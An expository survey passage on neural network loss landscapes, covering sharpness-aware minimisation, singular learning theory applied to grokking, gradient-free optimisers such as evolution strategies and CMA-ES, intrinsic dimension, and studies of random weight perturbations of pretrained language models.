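Pierre Foret and colleagues built an optimiser on the idea of flat minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. It minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights. Finding this worst point exactly would take too long, so each step uses an approximation:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights θ.
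2. Move uphill by a distance ρ, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Go back to θ and take a normal step with the second gradient.

Each SAM step needs two gradients instead of one. On the valley floor of the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)², the highest loss within a distance of 0.1 is about 0.02 around (1, 1) and about 1 around (10, 0.1). SAM therefore drifts along the floor towards (1, 1), although every point on the floor fits the data perfectly.

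SAM improved the accuracy of many image classifiers, but this alone doesn't prove flatness is responsible. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton found that SAM lowered sharpness at every batch size, while its benefit to accuracy on new data diminished as batches grew. Dinh's objection also applies to SAM's neighbourhood, because a distance of 0.1 is a small change to a weight of 10 but a large one to a weight of 0.1. Adaptive SAM, a later variant, scales the neighbourhood with the size of the weights. Zhanpeng Zhou and co-workers found that using SAM for only a few passes at the end of training avoided most of its extra computation and gave nearly the same flatness and accuracy as using it throughout.

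### A measure for degenerate minima

The formula for F that Zhou and colleagues use contains the logarithm of the product of all curvatures. Most minima of large networks have at least one curvature of zero, which makes that logarithm minus infinity. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory avoids the problem by measuring volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is at most ε above the loss at the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ, which here is not an eigenvalue, is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means that V(ε) shrinks slowly.

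Here are four losses of two weights, with the volume taken inside the square from −1 to 1:

| Loss | V(ε) for small ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | πε | 1 |
| x² | 4√ε | ½ |
| x²y² | about 2√ε · ln(1/ε) | ½ |
| x⁴ + y⁴ | about 3.7√ε | ½ |

With no flat directions, λ is half the number of weights. The Hessians of the last two losses are entirely zero at the origin, so curvature can't distinguish these minima from a region of constant loss, but the volume V(ε) can. Rescaling a ReLU unit multiplies V(ε) by a constant and doesn't change the exponent λ, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have λ = ½, and Dinh's objection doesn't apply.

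According to the theory, Bayesian learning, which weighs parameter settings by how well they explain the data, favours basins with a lower nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples and L is the loss per example. With 10,000 examples, a basin whose λ is lower by 10 is preferred even if its loss per example is up to about 0.009 higher.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, applied this measure to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, does well on new ones. They trained a network with one hidden layer of K units that square their input to do addition modulo a prime p. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, the network had 162,816 weights. They trained it from 100 random starts and estimated λ from the training data alone.

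Training accuracy soon reached its maximum while accuracy on new examples stayed low. The estimated λ rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new examples climbed. Cullen and colleagues also tracked the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which one can estimate by averaging vᵀHv over random vectors v. This sum rose and fell with λ during grokking, but afterwards it started to rise again while λ kept falling to a plateau. They conclude that the network kept getting simpler while its remaining non-flat directions became steeper, so curvature alone would misrepresent the change.

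The measurements support their view that grokking is a move from a complex basin to a simpler one, but their formulas don't clearly do so. For a network that memorises while its incoming weights stay frozen, the formula gives a λ of at most pK/2, or 27,136 here. For the later solution it gives a higher value, K(3p − 1)/2, or 80,896. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the first ignores the frozen weights and the second would be lower if the trained network effectively used fewer units. The final λ did grow in proportion to p and K, as the second formula predicts. The theory describes which basin a Bayesian learner would prefer, but it doesn't predict when gradient descent will get there.

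## Search without gradients as the number of weights grows

Gradient descent is slow in a badly conditioned landscape, but at every step it has the slope for each weight. A gradient-free optimiser gets only one number from each function evaluation, so it has to find by trial and error which directions reduce the loss. This gets harder as the number of weights grows, though often by much less than one would expect from the number alone.

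### What one random direction is worth

A random direction in a space of d weights is almost at right angles to the gradient when d is large. The absolute cosine of the angle between them averages about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.12 for 41 weights, 0.036 for 481 and 0.000025 for a billion. If a short step is taken along a random direction, whichever way lowers the loss, it achieves on average that fraction of the reduction from a step of the same length directly down the gradient.

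Search without gradients takes more steps as the number of weights grows, even on the loss ½‖θ‖², a perfectly round bowl. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 reaches the bottom in one step. A simple random search draws a random line through its current point and moves to the lowest point on that line. Each line lowers the loss by 1/d of its value on average, where d is the number of weights. Cutting the loss a hundredfold takes about 190 lines with 41 weights, 2,200 with 481 and 4.6 billion with a billion, and each line takes two loss evaluations. The bowl has no local minima or bad conditioning, so the whole difference comes from not having the gradient's direction.

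*Benchmark Functions for the CEC'2010 Special Session and Competition* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2010) gives two general reasons why search methods get worse with more variables. The volume of the space grows exponentially, and the properties of a function can change. Rosenbrock's function, a standard test problem with a curved valley, has one minimum in two variables but several in higher dimensions. Neural networks often change in the opposite way, since extra units removed most of the spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found. A wider network can therefore have fewer spurious minima even though a random step in it makes less progress.

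### Averaging a population into a gradient

An evolution strategy combines many poor directions into a better one. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used a simple version that keeps a single centre θ and a fixed noise size σ. For a loss, it works like this:

1. Draw n random lists of d numbers, ε₁ to ε_n, from a standard normal distribution.
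2. Compute the loss Lᵢ at each weight setting θ + σεᵢ.
3. Update the centre by θ ← θ − (α/(nσ)) Σ Lᵢεᵢ, where α is the learning rate.

If σ is small, Lᵢ is roughly L(θ) + σ(g·εᵢ), where g is the gradient. In the average of Lᵢεᵢ, the L(θ) term vanishes because εᵢ is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, and the average of (g·εᵢ)εᵢ is g. Salimans and his colleagues evaluated each εᵢ together with −εᵢ, which cancels L(θ) exactly, and replaced the scores with their ranks to limit the influence of outliers.

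In the two-weight network at w = 0.5 and a = 0.2, the gradient is (−0.13, −0.38). Suppose two random directions are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). The loss changes along them at rates of 0.06 and −0.50. Multiplying each direction by its rate and averaging gives a gradient estimate of (0.16, −0.39), which is about right for a but has the wrong sign for w.

Using more directions reduces this error, but slowly. *An Educated Guess* (Hübotter, Thill and colleagues, 2026) gives the average squared error for n directions and d weights as (d + 1)/n times the squared length of the gradient. The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is then about √(n/(n + d + 1)). Reaching a cosine of 0.2 takes about d/24 directions, or 42 million for a billion weights.

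Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient on an MNIST network with 3,274,634 weights. It was 3.9% with 10,000 evaluations per step and reached 20% with about 274,000. The formula gives almost exactly these figures if the evaluations came in mirrored pairs, so that they covered 5,000 and 137,000 directions. Backpropagation gets the exact gradient for the same batch with about as much computation as a few evaluations.

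The evolution strategy still worked quite well with this poor estimate, classifying 96.99% of test images correctly after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for SGD. Zhang, Clune and Stanley then added random noise to the true gradient until its correlation with the true gradient matched that of the evolution strategy's estimate, and got an almost identical learning curve. This substitute was fast enough for longer runs. After 40,000 steps it reached 98.39% with a 4% correlation and 98.99% with a 20% correlation, compared with 99.11% for SGD.

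Search with inaccurate gradient estimates can still work, partly because SGD's own gradients are noisy. Gradients from two random batches of 50 images had a correlation of only 39%. The errors in the estimates also point in a different direction at every step and largely cancel, while the true gradient changes slowly. Finally, most directions are nearly flat, so random movement along them does little harm.

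### How far the population can spread

The usual argument for searching with a population is that it can sample points beyond the nearest hill, which requires a large σ. But a random change of size σ to each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d. With σ = 0.01, that length is 0.06 for 41 weights and 316 for a billion.

*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) shows that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the network grows, the evolution strategy's average update approaches the ordinary gradient. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without limit, even on smooth functions. In the worst case, the population for a large network must therefore stay so close to its centre that it measures only the local slope, and the method loses its advantage on hilly landscapes. The worst case needn't occur, because the harm comes from the combined curvature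 of all directions, and in many networks most directions contribute little.

### Why full CMA-ES stops being practical

For a network with d weights, CMA-ES stores the shape of its distribution as a symmetric d × d matrix with d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries. For 481 weights, that is 115,921 entries. For the MNIST network with 3.3 million weights, it is 5.4 trillion, or about 21 terabytes in 32-bit arithmetic, and for a billion weights it is about 2 exabytes.

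Computation grows even faster. Drawing a candidate means multiplying by the matrix, which takes about d² operations, and CMA-ES must occasionally decompose the matrix, which takes about d³. Each evaluation returns only one number, while the shape has roughly d²/2 unknowns, so the number of evaluations needed to learn it grows roughly as d².

Some variants save memory and computation by storing less of the distribution's shape. The separable CMA-ES that Raymond Ros and Nikolaus Hansen proposed in 2008 keeps only the diagonal of the covariance matrix, one number per weight. It can stretch the distribution along individual weights, much as Adam scales each weight's step, but not along a valley that cuts across several weights. Limited-memory variants, which Ilya Loshchilov introduced in 2014, keep a small number of recent search directions instead of the matrix. They can learn one such valley,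 but not hundreds of different curvatures at once. Salimans and his colleagues kept the distribution round and passed the estimated gradient to an optimiser such as Adam.

### Intrinsic dimension

Search is easier than the number of weights suggests when many directions don't affect the loss. If the loss depends on only k of the d directions and is flat along the rest, random changes in the flat directions don't alter it, and the evolution strategy behaves exactly as it would with k weights.

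Salimans and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model whose inputs are all duplicated. This doubles the number of weights but makes the model no harder to train, provided one halves the learning rate and the variance of the noise. (They write that one halves the standard deviation, but the two searches match when one halves the variance instead.) In their experiments on Atari games, the larger of two networks did slightly better on average.

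Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, found a way to estimate how many directions matter:

1. Choose random starting weights θ₀ and freeze them.
2. Draw a random matrix P with D rows, one per weight, and d columns of length 1, and freeze it too.
3. Set θ = θ₀ + Pz and train only the d numbers in z, starting from zero. The network can now move only within a random d-dimensional slice of its weight space.
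4. Repeat with larger d until the network reaches 90% of the performance of the best network trained in the ordinary way. That value of d is the intrinsic dimension.

The method works because a random slice will miss a small set of solutions but hit a large one. In three dimensions, a random line almost always misses another line but almost always hits a plane. Li's team tested the method on a problem with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100, where the first group must sum to 1, the second to 2 and so on. The solutions form a 990-dimensional set, and training first succeeded when the slice had d = 10 dimensions.

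| Task | Network | Weights | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| MNIST | convolutional (LeNet) | 44,426 | 290 |
| Simulated humanoid walking | fully connected | 166,673 | 700 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional (LeNet) | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| Atari game Pong | convolutional | 1,005,974 | 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
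| MNIST with random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet | convolutional (SqueezeNet) | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

Li et al. (2018) trained 20 fully connected networks of different widths and depths on MNIST. The number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension by a factor of only 1.33. Nearly every added weight therefore added a dimension to the set of solutions.

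The measured intrinsic dimension depends heavily on the threshold. On MNIST, 90% is far below what a good network achieves, and fully matching the best network could take almost as many dimensions as there are weights. The ImageNet result also shows that not all networks have low intrinsic dimension.

For the 199,210-weight network, the exact gradient within a random 750-dimensional slice has a cosine of about 0.06 with the full gradient, about the same as an estimate from 750 random directions in the full space. Restricting the search to the slice therefore doesn't give a better direction, but it makes full CMA-ES possible by shrinking its covariance matrix from 20 billion distinct entries to 281,625.

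A direction can also be flat for one batch of examples and not for the next. Hübotter and colleagues point out that in a layer with more inputs than there are examples in the batch, many weight changes have no effect on the layer's output for that batch. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, this holds for at least 90% of the directions. An evolution strategy still moves the weights randomly along these directions, which can damage the network's answers to other examples. Hübotter's group therefore concentrates the random changes on directions in which the layer's inputs are strong. This brings the estimate closer to the true gradient but introduces a bias that one has to correct for or accept.

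### Particle swarms and saturated units

Many early trials used very small networks. Sun (2024) reviews this history in *Application of Multimodal Optimization Metaheuristics to Training of Artificial Neural Networks*. In 1989, David Montana and Lawrence Davis trained a network of 126 weights with a genetic algorithm and reported that the algorithm beat backpropagation, but they allowed it more iterations. Later studies of swarm methods typically used 100 to 200 weights.

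A particle swarm updates each candidate x, weight by weight, by

v ← ωv + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(b − x), then x ← x + v,

where p is the best point the candidate has visited, b is the best point its neighbours or the swarm have found, r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1, and ω, c₁ and c₂ are constants. In *Impact of noise on a dynamical system* (2015), for example, a swarm of 50 replaces backpropagation in a network with one hidden layer.

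Random movement tends to saturate the hidden units. If a tanh unit has 100 inputs of size 1 and its weights vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, its total input has a standard deviation of 10. Tanh is nearly flat beyond about 3, so most candidates have this unit stuck near −1 or 1. Changing their weights then barely changes their losses, so the swarm can't easily tell which candidates are better. Anna Rakitianskaia and Andries Engelbrecht studied swarm-trained classifiers in 2015 and found that some saturation was necessary but too much led to poor training. Adding particles may not fix this kind of failure, because it comes from plateaus in the loss.

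Saturation can also favour a gradient-free method. Sun describes a network that an evolution strategy trained successfully after backpropagation failed because the hidden units saturated too early. Saturation can create a plateau where the gradient is almost zero, but an evolution strategy can still find points beyond the plateau if it spreads its candidates widely enough.

### Reward landscapes

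In reinforcement learning, a network called a policy chooses the actions of an agent, such as a game player or a simulated robot. The landscape is the total reward, or return, as a function of the policy's weights, so higher is better. If the actions are discrete, a small change in the weights usually leaves every action the same, so the return stays constant and the landscape has plateaus. A change that does alter an action can make the return jump, which creates a cliff.

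Suppose an agent with one weight w jumps over a gap whenever 2w > 1, and earns 10 points if it jumps. The return is 0 up to w = 0.5 and 10 beyond it, so the slope is zero everywhere except at that threshold, where it is undefined. An evolution strategy instead follows the slope of the average return over its population. With the population centred at w = 0 and σ = 0.5, about 16% of candidates lie beyond the threshold, and the slope of the average is 4.8. With σ = 0.1, only about three in ten million candidates lie beyond it, and the slope is 0.00015. Averaging therefore helps only if the noise is large enough to reach the threshold, and large networks limit how much noise is safe.

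The blur also favours policies far from a cliff. With σ = 0.5, the average return is 5.8 at w = 0.6 and 9.8 at w = 1.5, although both weights earn 10. Zhang, Clune and Stanley mention related work by Joel Lehman and co-workers that found evolution strategies tend to move towards such robust regions.

Policy gradient methods, the main alternative, instead blur the landscape by sampling actions from a probability distribution. The noise in their gradient estimates grows with the number of actions in an episode, whereas an evolution strategy's noise depends on the number of weights. Evolution strategies therefore have an advantage in long episodes where actions have lasting effects.

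Salimans and colleagues compared an evolution strategy with policy gradient methods. On simulated robots, using policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, the evolution strategy needed 0.3 to 1.2 times as much simulated experience to match the policy gradient method TRPO on four easier tasks, and 7 to 8 times as much on two harder ones. On 51 Atari games, it did better than the policy gradient method A3C on 23 and worse on 28, with about three times as much game play but about the same amount of network computation. The method also runs well in parallel because workers exchange single numbers instead of whole gradients. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in 10 minutes on 1,440 processor cores, compared with 11 hours on 18 cores.

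Plateaus were also a problem on some Atari games, where randomly changed policies always took the same action whatever was on the screen, so the population earned almost no rewards to compare. Rescaling the signals inside the network made the landscape easier to search without changing the game. The early policies became more sensitive to the image, which fixed the problem in most games.

### A genetic algorithm on four million weights

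Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, asked whether a method that doesn't estimate a gradient could train policies with over 4 million weights. In each generation, their genetic algorithm kept the best members of a population of about 1,000, added random noise to copies of them, and carried the best one over unchanged. It didn't use crossover.

Across 13 Atari games, the genetic algorithm beat A3C, the evolution strategy and DQN (a method that learns the value of each action) on 6 games each. These comparisons are rough, because DQN had less game play and the A3C scores came from a different test procedure. On the humanoid, though, the genetic algorithm took about 15 times as long as the evolution strategy and ended up slightly worse. This may be because it uses only the best candidates, while an evolution strategy averages information from all of them, which helps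 when the landscape has a consistent slope.

The most informative baseline was pure random search, in which Such's team drew policies from the starting distribution and kept the best. The genetic algorithm beat random search on every game, but random search beat DQN on 3 games, the evolution strategy on 3 and A3C on 6. In under an hour, it found a Frostbite policy that scored 3,620, whereas DQN averaged 797 after 7 to 10 days. Good policies for some of these games are evidently common near the usual starting weights. Finding one in those games doesn't require an accurate gradient, and success there is weak evidence of how well a method scales.

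Gradient-free methods can also fail on deceptive landscapes. In one maze task, the robot's reward rises as its straight-line distance to the goal falls, which leads it into dead ends. The genetic algorithm and the evolution strategy both got stuck, as did two gradient-based methods, DQN and a policy gradient method. The robot reached the goal only when Such and his colleagues replaced the reward with a different objective, selecting the policies whose behaviour differed most from that of earlier ones.

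### Physics-informed networks

A physics-informed network learns to satisfy a differential equation and its boundary conditions instead of matching labelled examples. *Neuroevolution of Physics-Informed Neural Nets* (Sung, Ooi and colleagues, 2022) argues that such networks start near a bad local minimum. In one of its examples, 6u′ = u″ with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, any constant function satisfies the equation but not both boundary conditions. The best constant, 0.5, gives a loss of 0.25.

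One study trained networks of 240 to 260 weights on five problems for 60 seconds each, using CMA-ES, a related evolution strategy called xNES, and two forms of gradient descent. On one problem, SGD barely moved from the constant solution and ended at a loss of 0.240, while CMA-ES reached 0.00001. CMA-ES had the smallest prediction error on four of the five problems, and xNES had the smallest on the fifth.

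The evidence for a local minimum is weaker than the evidence that SGD got stuck. If we mix a share t of the true solution into the constant 0.5, the equation still holds exactly and the loss is 0.25(1 − t)², which falls steadily as t grows. So there is a downhill path in the space of functions, although a small network may not be able to follow it closely. Sung's team found that the two main curvatures at the start were 509.6 and 35.7, which they took as a sign of a nearby minimum. But two positive curvatures out of 250 can't rule out a way down. The larger one does show a steep direction, which limits the step size of gradient descent to about 0.004, and only the smallest learning rate the team tried, 0.001, is below that.

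Bad conditioning, which CMA-ES adapts to, therefore explains the result at least as well as a local minimum does. The comparison also left out Adam and L-BFGS, though Sung and colleagues acknowledge that L-BFGS can improve these networks. CMA-ES is clearly a serious option for a few hundred weights, but the comparison doesn't show whether it beats a good curvature-based optimiser.

### Trials since 2024, and when to give up the gradient

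Ordinary supervised learning remains the worst case for gradient-free search, because the gradient is exact for each batch and takes little computation. Sun added niching to genetic algorithms, which lowers the score of candidates that crowd together so that the population keeps exploring several basins. Niching helped considerably, as did combining the genetic algorithm with SGD, but SGD and Adam still performed better in a fair comparison. This suggests that low diversity was only part of the problem.

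By contrast, simple genetic algorithms and differential evolution did well on control tasks in *Eventually, All You Need is a Simple Evolutionary Algorithm* (El Saliby, Nadizar and colleagues, 2024), which tested them on policies for navigation and for modular soft robots. More sophisticated algorithms beat them on standard test functions, so a ranking on smooth mathematical functions may not carry over to policies. El Saliby and colleagues suggest that crossover helps in rugged landscapes, but this is still a hypothesis, and Such's genetic algorithm did not use crossover.

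Sarkar and colleagues ran the largest trial from random starting weights. Their method, EGGROLL, builds each random change to a weight matrix by multiplying a random column by a random row. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million, and a graphics processor can evaluate many candidates together. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that this adds only 0.098% to the sampling variance at this width. Each evaluation takes less computation, but a good gradient estimate still needs as many evaluations.

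Sarkar's team used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent language model whose weights were all 8-bit integers, which rules out ordinary backpropagation. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, while a population of 2 did far worse. A transformer with the same number of layers and the same width, trained by SGD on batches of the same size, reached 3.58. The evolution strategy used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as SGD. The result shows that evolution strategies can train a language model from scratch if computation is plentiful and text is scarce. It isn't evidence that they train language models better than gradient methods, because the two networks also differed in design and plain SGD is a weak choice for transformers.

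The case for gradient-free search is clearest for networks that backpropagation can't handle directly, such as integer networks and spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) trains spiking networks from random weights with EGGROLL. In reinforcement learning, gradient-free and gradient-based methods are more evenly matched, because the gradient estimates are noisy too. On small, badly conditioned problems, full CMA-ES can outperform gradient methods because it learns the shape of the valley. The presence of many local minima, the traditional argument for evolutionary training, doesn't seem to be the main reason to use it in any of these cases.

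Search without gradients is a different problem when it starts from trained weights. Evolution strategies now rival reinforcement learning for adapting pretrained language models, according to *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), even though these models have billions of weights and the populations are often far smaller.

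## Random changes to pretrained language models

That small populations are enough to adapt a pretrained language model suggests that the landscape around its weights is unusually easy to search. Most studies of that landscape use the same basic experiment:

1. Start from the trained weights and choose a noise size σ, often 0.001.
2. Add an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every weight.
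3. Score the changed model on a fixed set of questions, often 200.
4. Repeat with fresh noise hundreds or thousands of times, and compare the scores with the original model's.

The height of this landscape is a task score, such as the share of problems solved, so higher is better. The training loss instead averages over all kinds of text, so weights at a minimum of that loss can be far from the best weights for any one task. At σ = 0.001, the total change has a length of about 22 in a model with 0.5 billion weights and about 179 in one with 32 billion.

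### How many random changes help

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define the solution density as the probability that a random change improves the score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ], where ε is noise of size σ.

Gan and Isola measured the density of good solutions in Qwen2.5, a family of open Alibaba models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The density grew steadily with model size, including for a margin of 5 percentage points. They also counted how many of 500 changed models scored at least as well as the original. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. They describe small models as being in a "needle in a haystack" regime and large ones as being in a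 "thicket" of good solutions.

A change that neither helps nor harms on average would match or beat the original about half the time, so the 64% is less impressive than it sounds. Much of the trend could therefore come from large models tolerating noise better. The density at a margin of 5 points is stronger evidence of improvement. Noise of a given size may also disturb a small model's computation more than a large one's, which would make the weights around the small model look worse.

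Changes that help on one task often hurt on another. Gan and Isola ranked 500 changed models on each of seven tasks and computed one minus the average correlation between the rankings, so 0 means the rankings are identical and 1 means they are unrelated. This value rose with model size, which they interpret as a sign that the changed models are specialists. But rankings that reflect mostly chance would also be unrelated, so this measure alone can't show specialisation.

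Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a one-dimensional signal. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 random changes gave a good continuation of a straight line. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves and other shapes, some did. After pretraining on lines alone, the network was already nearly perfect and random changes couldn't improve it. Variety in the pretraining data therefore seems to matter, although they leave open why thickets form in language models.

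### Guessing, selecting and voting

RandOpt draws N randomly changed copies of a pretrained model (usually 5,000), scores each on 200 training examples, and keeps the best K (usually 50). It uses no gradients and no sequence of steps. For a new question, all K models answer and RandOpt returns the most common answer.

Gan and Isola compared it with an evolution strategy and with two forms of reinforcement learning, giving each method the same amount of training computation. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the model's behaviour. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. These are the accuracies on Countdown, in per cent:

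| Model | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy, 50 votes | RandOpt, 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 6.7 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 39.7 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 75.6 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 63.6 |

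RandOpt takes a vote over 50 answers to each question, whereas PPO, GRPO and the plain evolution strategy give one answer. A fairer comparison is with the evolution strategy plus a vote. Across six models and seven tasks, this scored higher than RandOpt in 26 cases and lower in 15, with one tie. RandOpt's main advantage is speed, because it can test all its random changes to the weights at the same time. On 200 processors, a run with 2,000 random changes brought OLMo-3 to 70% on Countdown in 3.2 minutes.

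Most of the gain comes from the vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) compares the single best changed model with the vote of all 50. On Countdown, the best changed version of Llama-3.1 scored 10.7%, no better than the original, while the vote scored 63.6%. For the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the scores were 9.1% and 52.7%.

A vote among models can be accurate even if no single model is, as long as correct answers match and wrong answers vary. Suppose each of 50 models has an independent 10% chance of answering correctly, and no wrong answer appears more than twice. The correct answer wins whenever at least three models give it, which happens 89% of the time.

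Part of RandOpt's gain comes from formatting. On GSM8K with the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, RandOpt reached 86.7% accuracy. Of that, 19.0 points came from problems the original model had solved but written in a form the checker rejected, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

Answering with 50 models takes a lot of computation, so Gan and Isola trained a single model on the answers of the 50. This raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% that the 50 models reached by voting, and required about 2% more training computation. RandOpt failed on networks without pretraining and on a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion weights.

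### The same gains without touching the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced large gains from RandOpt in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, but dispute the explanation for them. They first added noise to only part of OLMo-3. On Countdown, the unmodified model scored 66.6% and full RandOpt scored 90.8%. Adding noise to a single component of the model's first block still gave at least 85% of that gain.

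Dufour and colleagues then left all the weights unchanged and added a random number to each token's logit, the score a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. They kept these numbers the same for every step and every question. Each set of numbers defines one "member", which they scored, selected and used for voting exactly as in RandOpt. The added numbers mostly affect close decisions. With noise of size 1, a token whose logit is 0.5 below the top token's overtakes it 36% of the time, while one that is 5 below does so about 0.02% of the time.

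The table compares the methods at 5,000 guesses and 50 votes, using Gan and Isola's code and data. The last column gives the result of a vote among 50 answers sampled from the unchanged model, with no selection.

| Task and model | Original | Noise on all weights | Bias on the logits | Unchanged model, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
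| Countdown, Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| Countdown, OLMo-3, 7 billion | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81.0 | 87.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems), OLMo-3 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |

Logit bias did significantly better than weight noise on three of 28 model-task pairs and significantly worse on three. On the other 22, the difference was within chance.

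The last column matters most because, for the stronger models, sampling from the original and voting did about as well as searching for changed models. Gan and Isola also tried this baseline but found it much weaker. On Countdown, they report 12.8% for the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and 66.8% for OLMo-3, while Dufour and colleagues got 56.1% and 92.0%. The case for thickets depends heavily on which figures are right, and sampling settings can change them a lot. Dufour's group used a temperature (the setting for how randomly the model picks tokens) of 0.7 throughout, rather than choosing the best value on the test questions.

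Selection still helps weaker models, as the first row of the table shows. It can work only if a member keeps the same noise from one question to the next, as it does with a fixed bias or a fixed change to the weights. Ordinary sampling draws new randomness each time, so a good score on the selection questions doesn't predict anything about later answers.

Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity by noting that a small change ε to the weights shifts the logits by roughly Jε, where J is the matrix of the logits' derivatives with respect to the weights. At σ = 0.001, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed the model's preferred next token, but at σ = 0.004 it reproduced only 47.2%. So in the range where RandOpt works, weight noise acts largely as a complicated kind of logit noise.

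The selected changes also didn't appear to lie in a distinct region of weight space. Their directions were no more alike than those of random changes, and averaging the weights of 50 of them raised OLMo-3's Countdown score by less than 2 points. The best single change gained 11 points on the questions used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones.

Tests on a vision model with 6.7 billion weights gave similar results. On data that differed from the training set, weight noise raised accuracy by at most one point, while adding random biases to the class scores raised it by 5 to 6 points.

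### Are single changed models ever better?

Dufour and colleagues accept that good models may exist near the pretrained weights, but argue that the reported gains don't require them. Both sides agree that RandOpt raises scores, but they disagree about whether individual changed models are really better at the task.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked for such models without a vote. They tried 300 random changes at each of several noise sizes on 18 models from seven families, choosing the sizes for each model by how much they disturbed its internal signals. They scored the changed models on 32 questions, kept the best 20, and tested those on 64 new questions. They counted a model as an "expert" if it gained at least 10 points on the new questions and still wrote fluently.

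On GSM8K, they found experts in 12 of the 18 models. The average share of experts among the best 20 was 20%, but it ranged from 87% for the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and a newer 9-billion-weight Qwen to at most 3% for ten of the models. A 27-billion-weight Qwen reached 12%, so size is clearly not the only thing that matters, although a model that already solves more than 90% of the problems can't gain 10 points. On 64 questions, 10 points means only 7 more correct answers, so luck may explain the lowest nonzero shares.

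Gröger and colleagues also searched for changes that produce nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, copying the input or applying a letter cipher. They found experts in only 12 of 162 combinations of model and behaviour. Good solutions are therefore not dense for every kind of task, even when the model can easily learn the behaviour.

The paper explains this by proposing that the pretrained model already has most of the ability it needs and requires only a constant shift in its internal signals. To test this, it uses a "shift adapter", which adds one learned list of numbers to those signals at each layer, the same for every input. Across 17 tasks, the adapter raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning with a small number of extra weights, reached 74.5% with about 200 times as many adjustable numbers on one of the models.

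On this account, a random change produces an expert if it pushes in roughly the right direction by roughly the right amount. To measure how large this target is, Gröger and colleagues rotated and rescaled each trained push and recorded the range over which it kept half its effect. The search found no experts among the quarter of combinations with the smallest targets, but found them in 17% of the quarter with the largest. However, a shift adapter trained on an expert's answers reproduced only 48% of the expert's improvement, while one trained on another shift adapter's answers reproduced 92% of that adapter's improvement. The rest of the expert's improvement may require more than a constant push.

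In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) picked 64 random directions in weight space and searched for a good combination of them and a good noise size. After each trial, they fitted a statistical model to the scores so far and used it to choose the next point instead of guessing.

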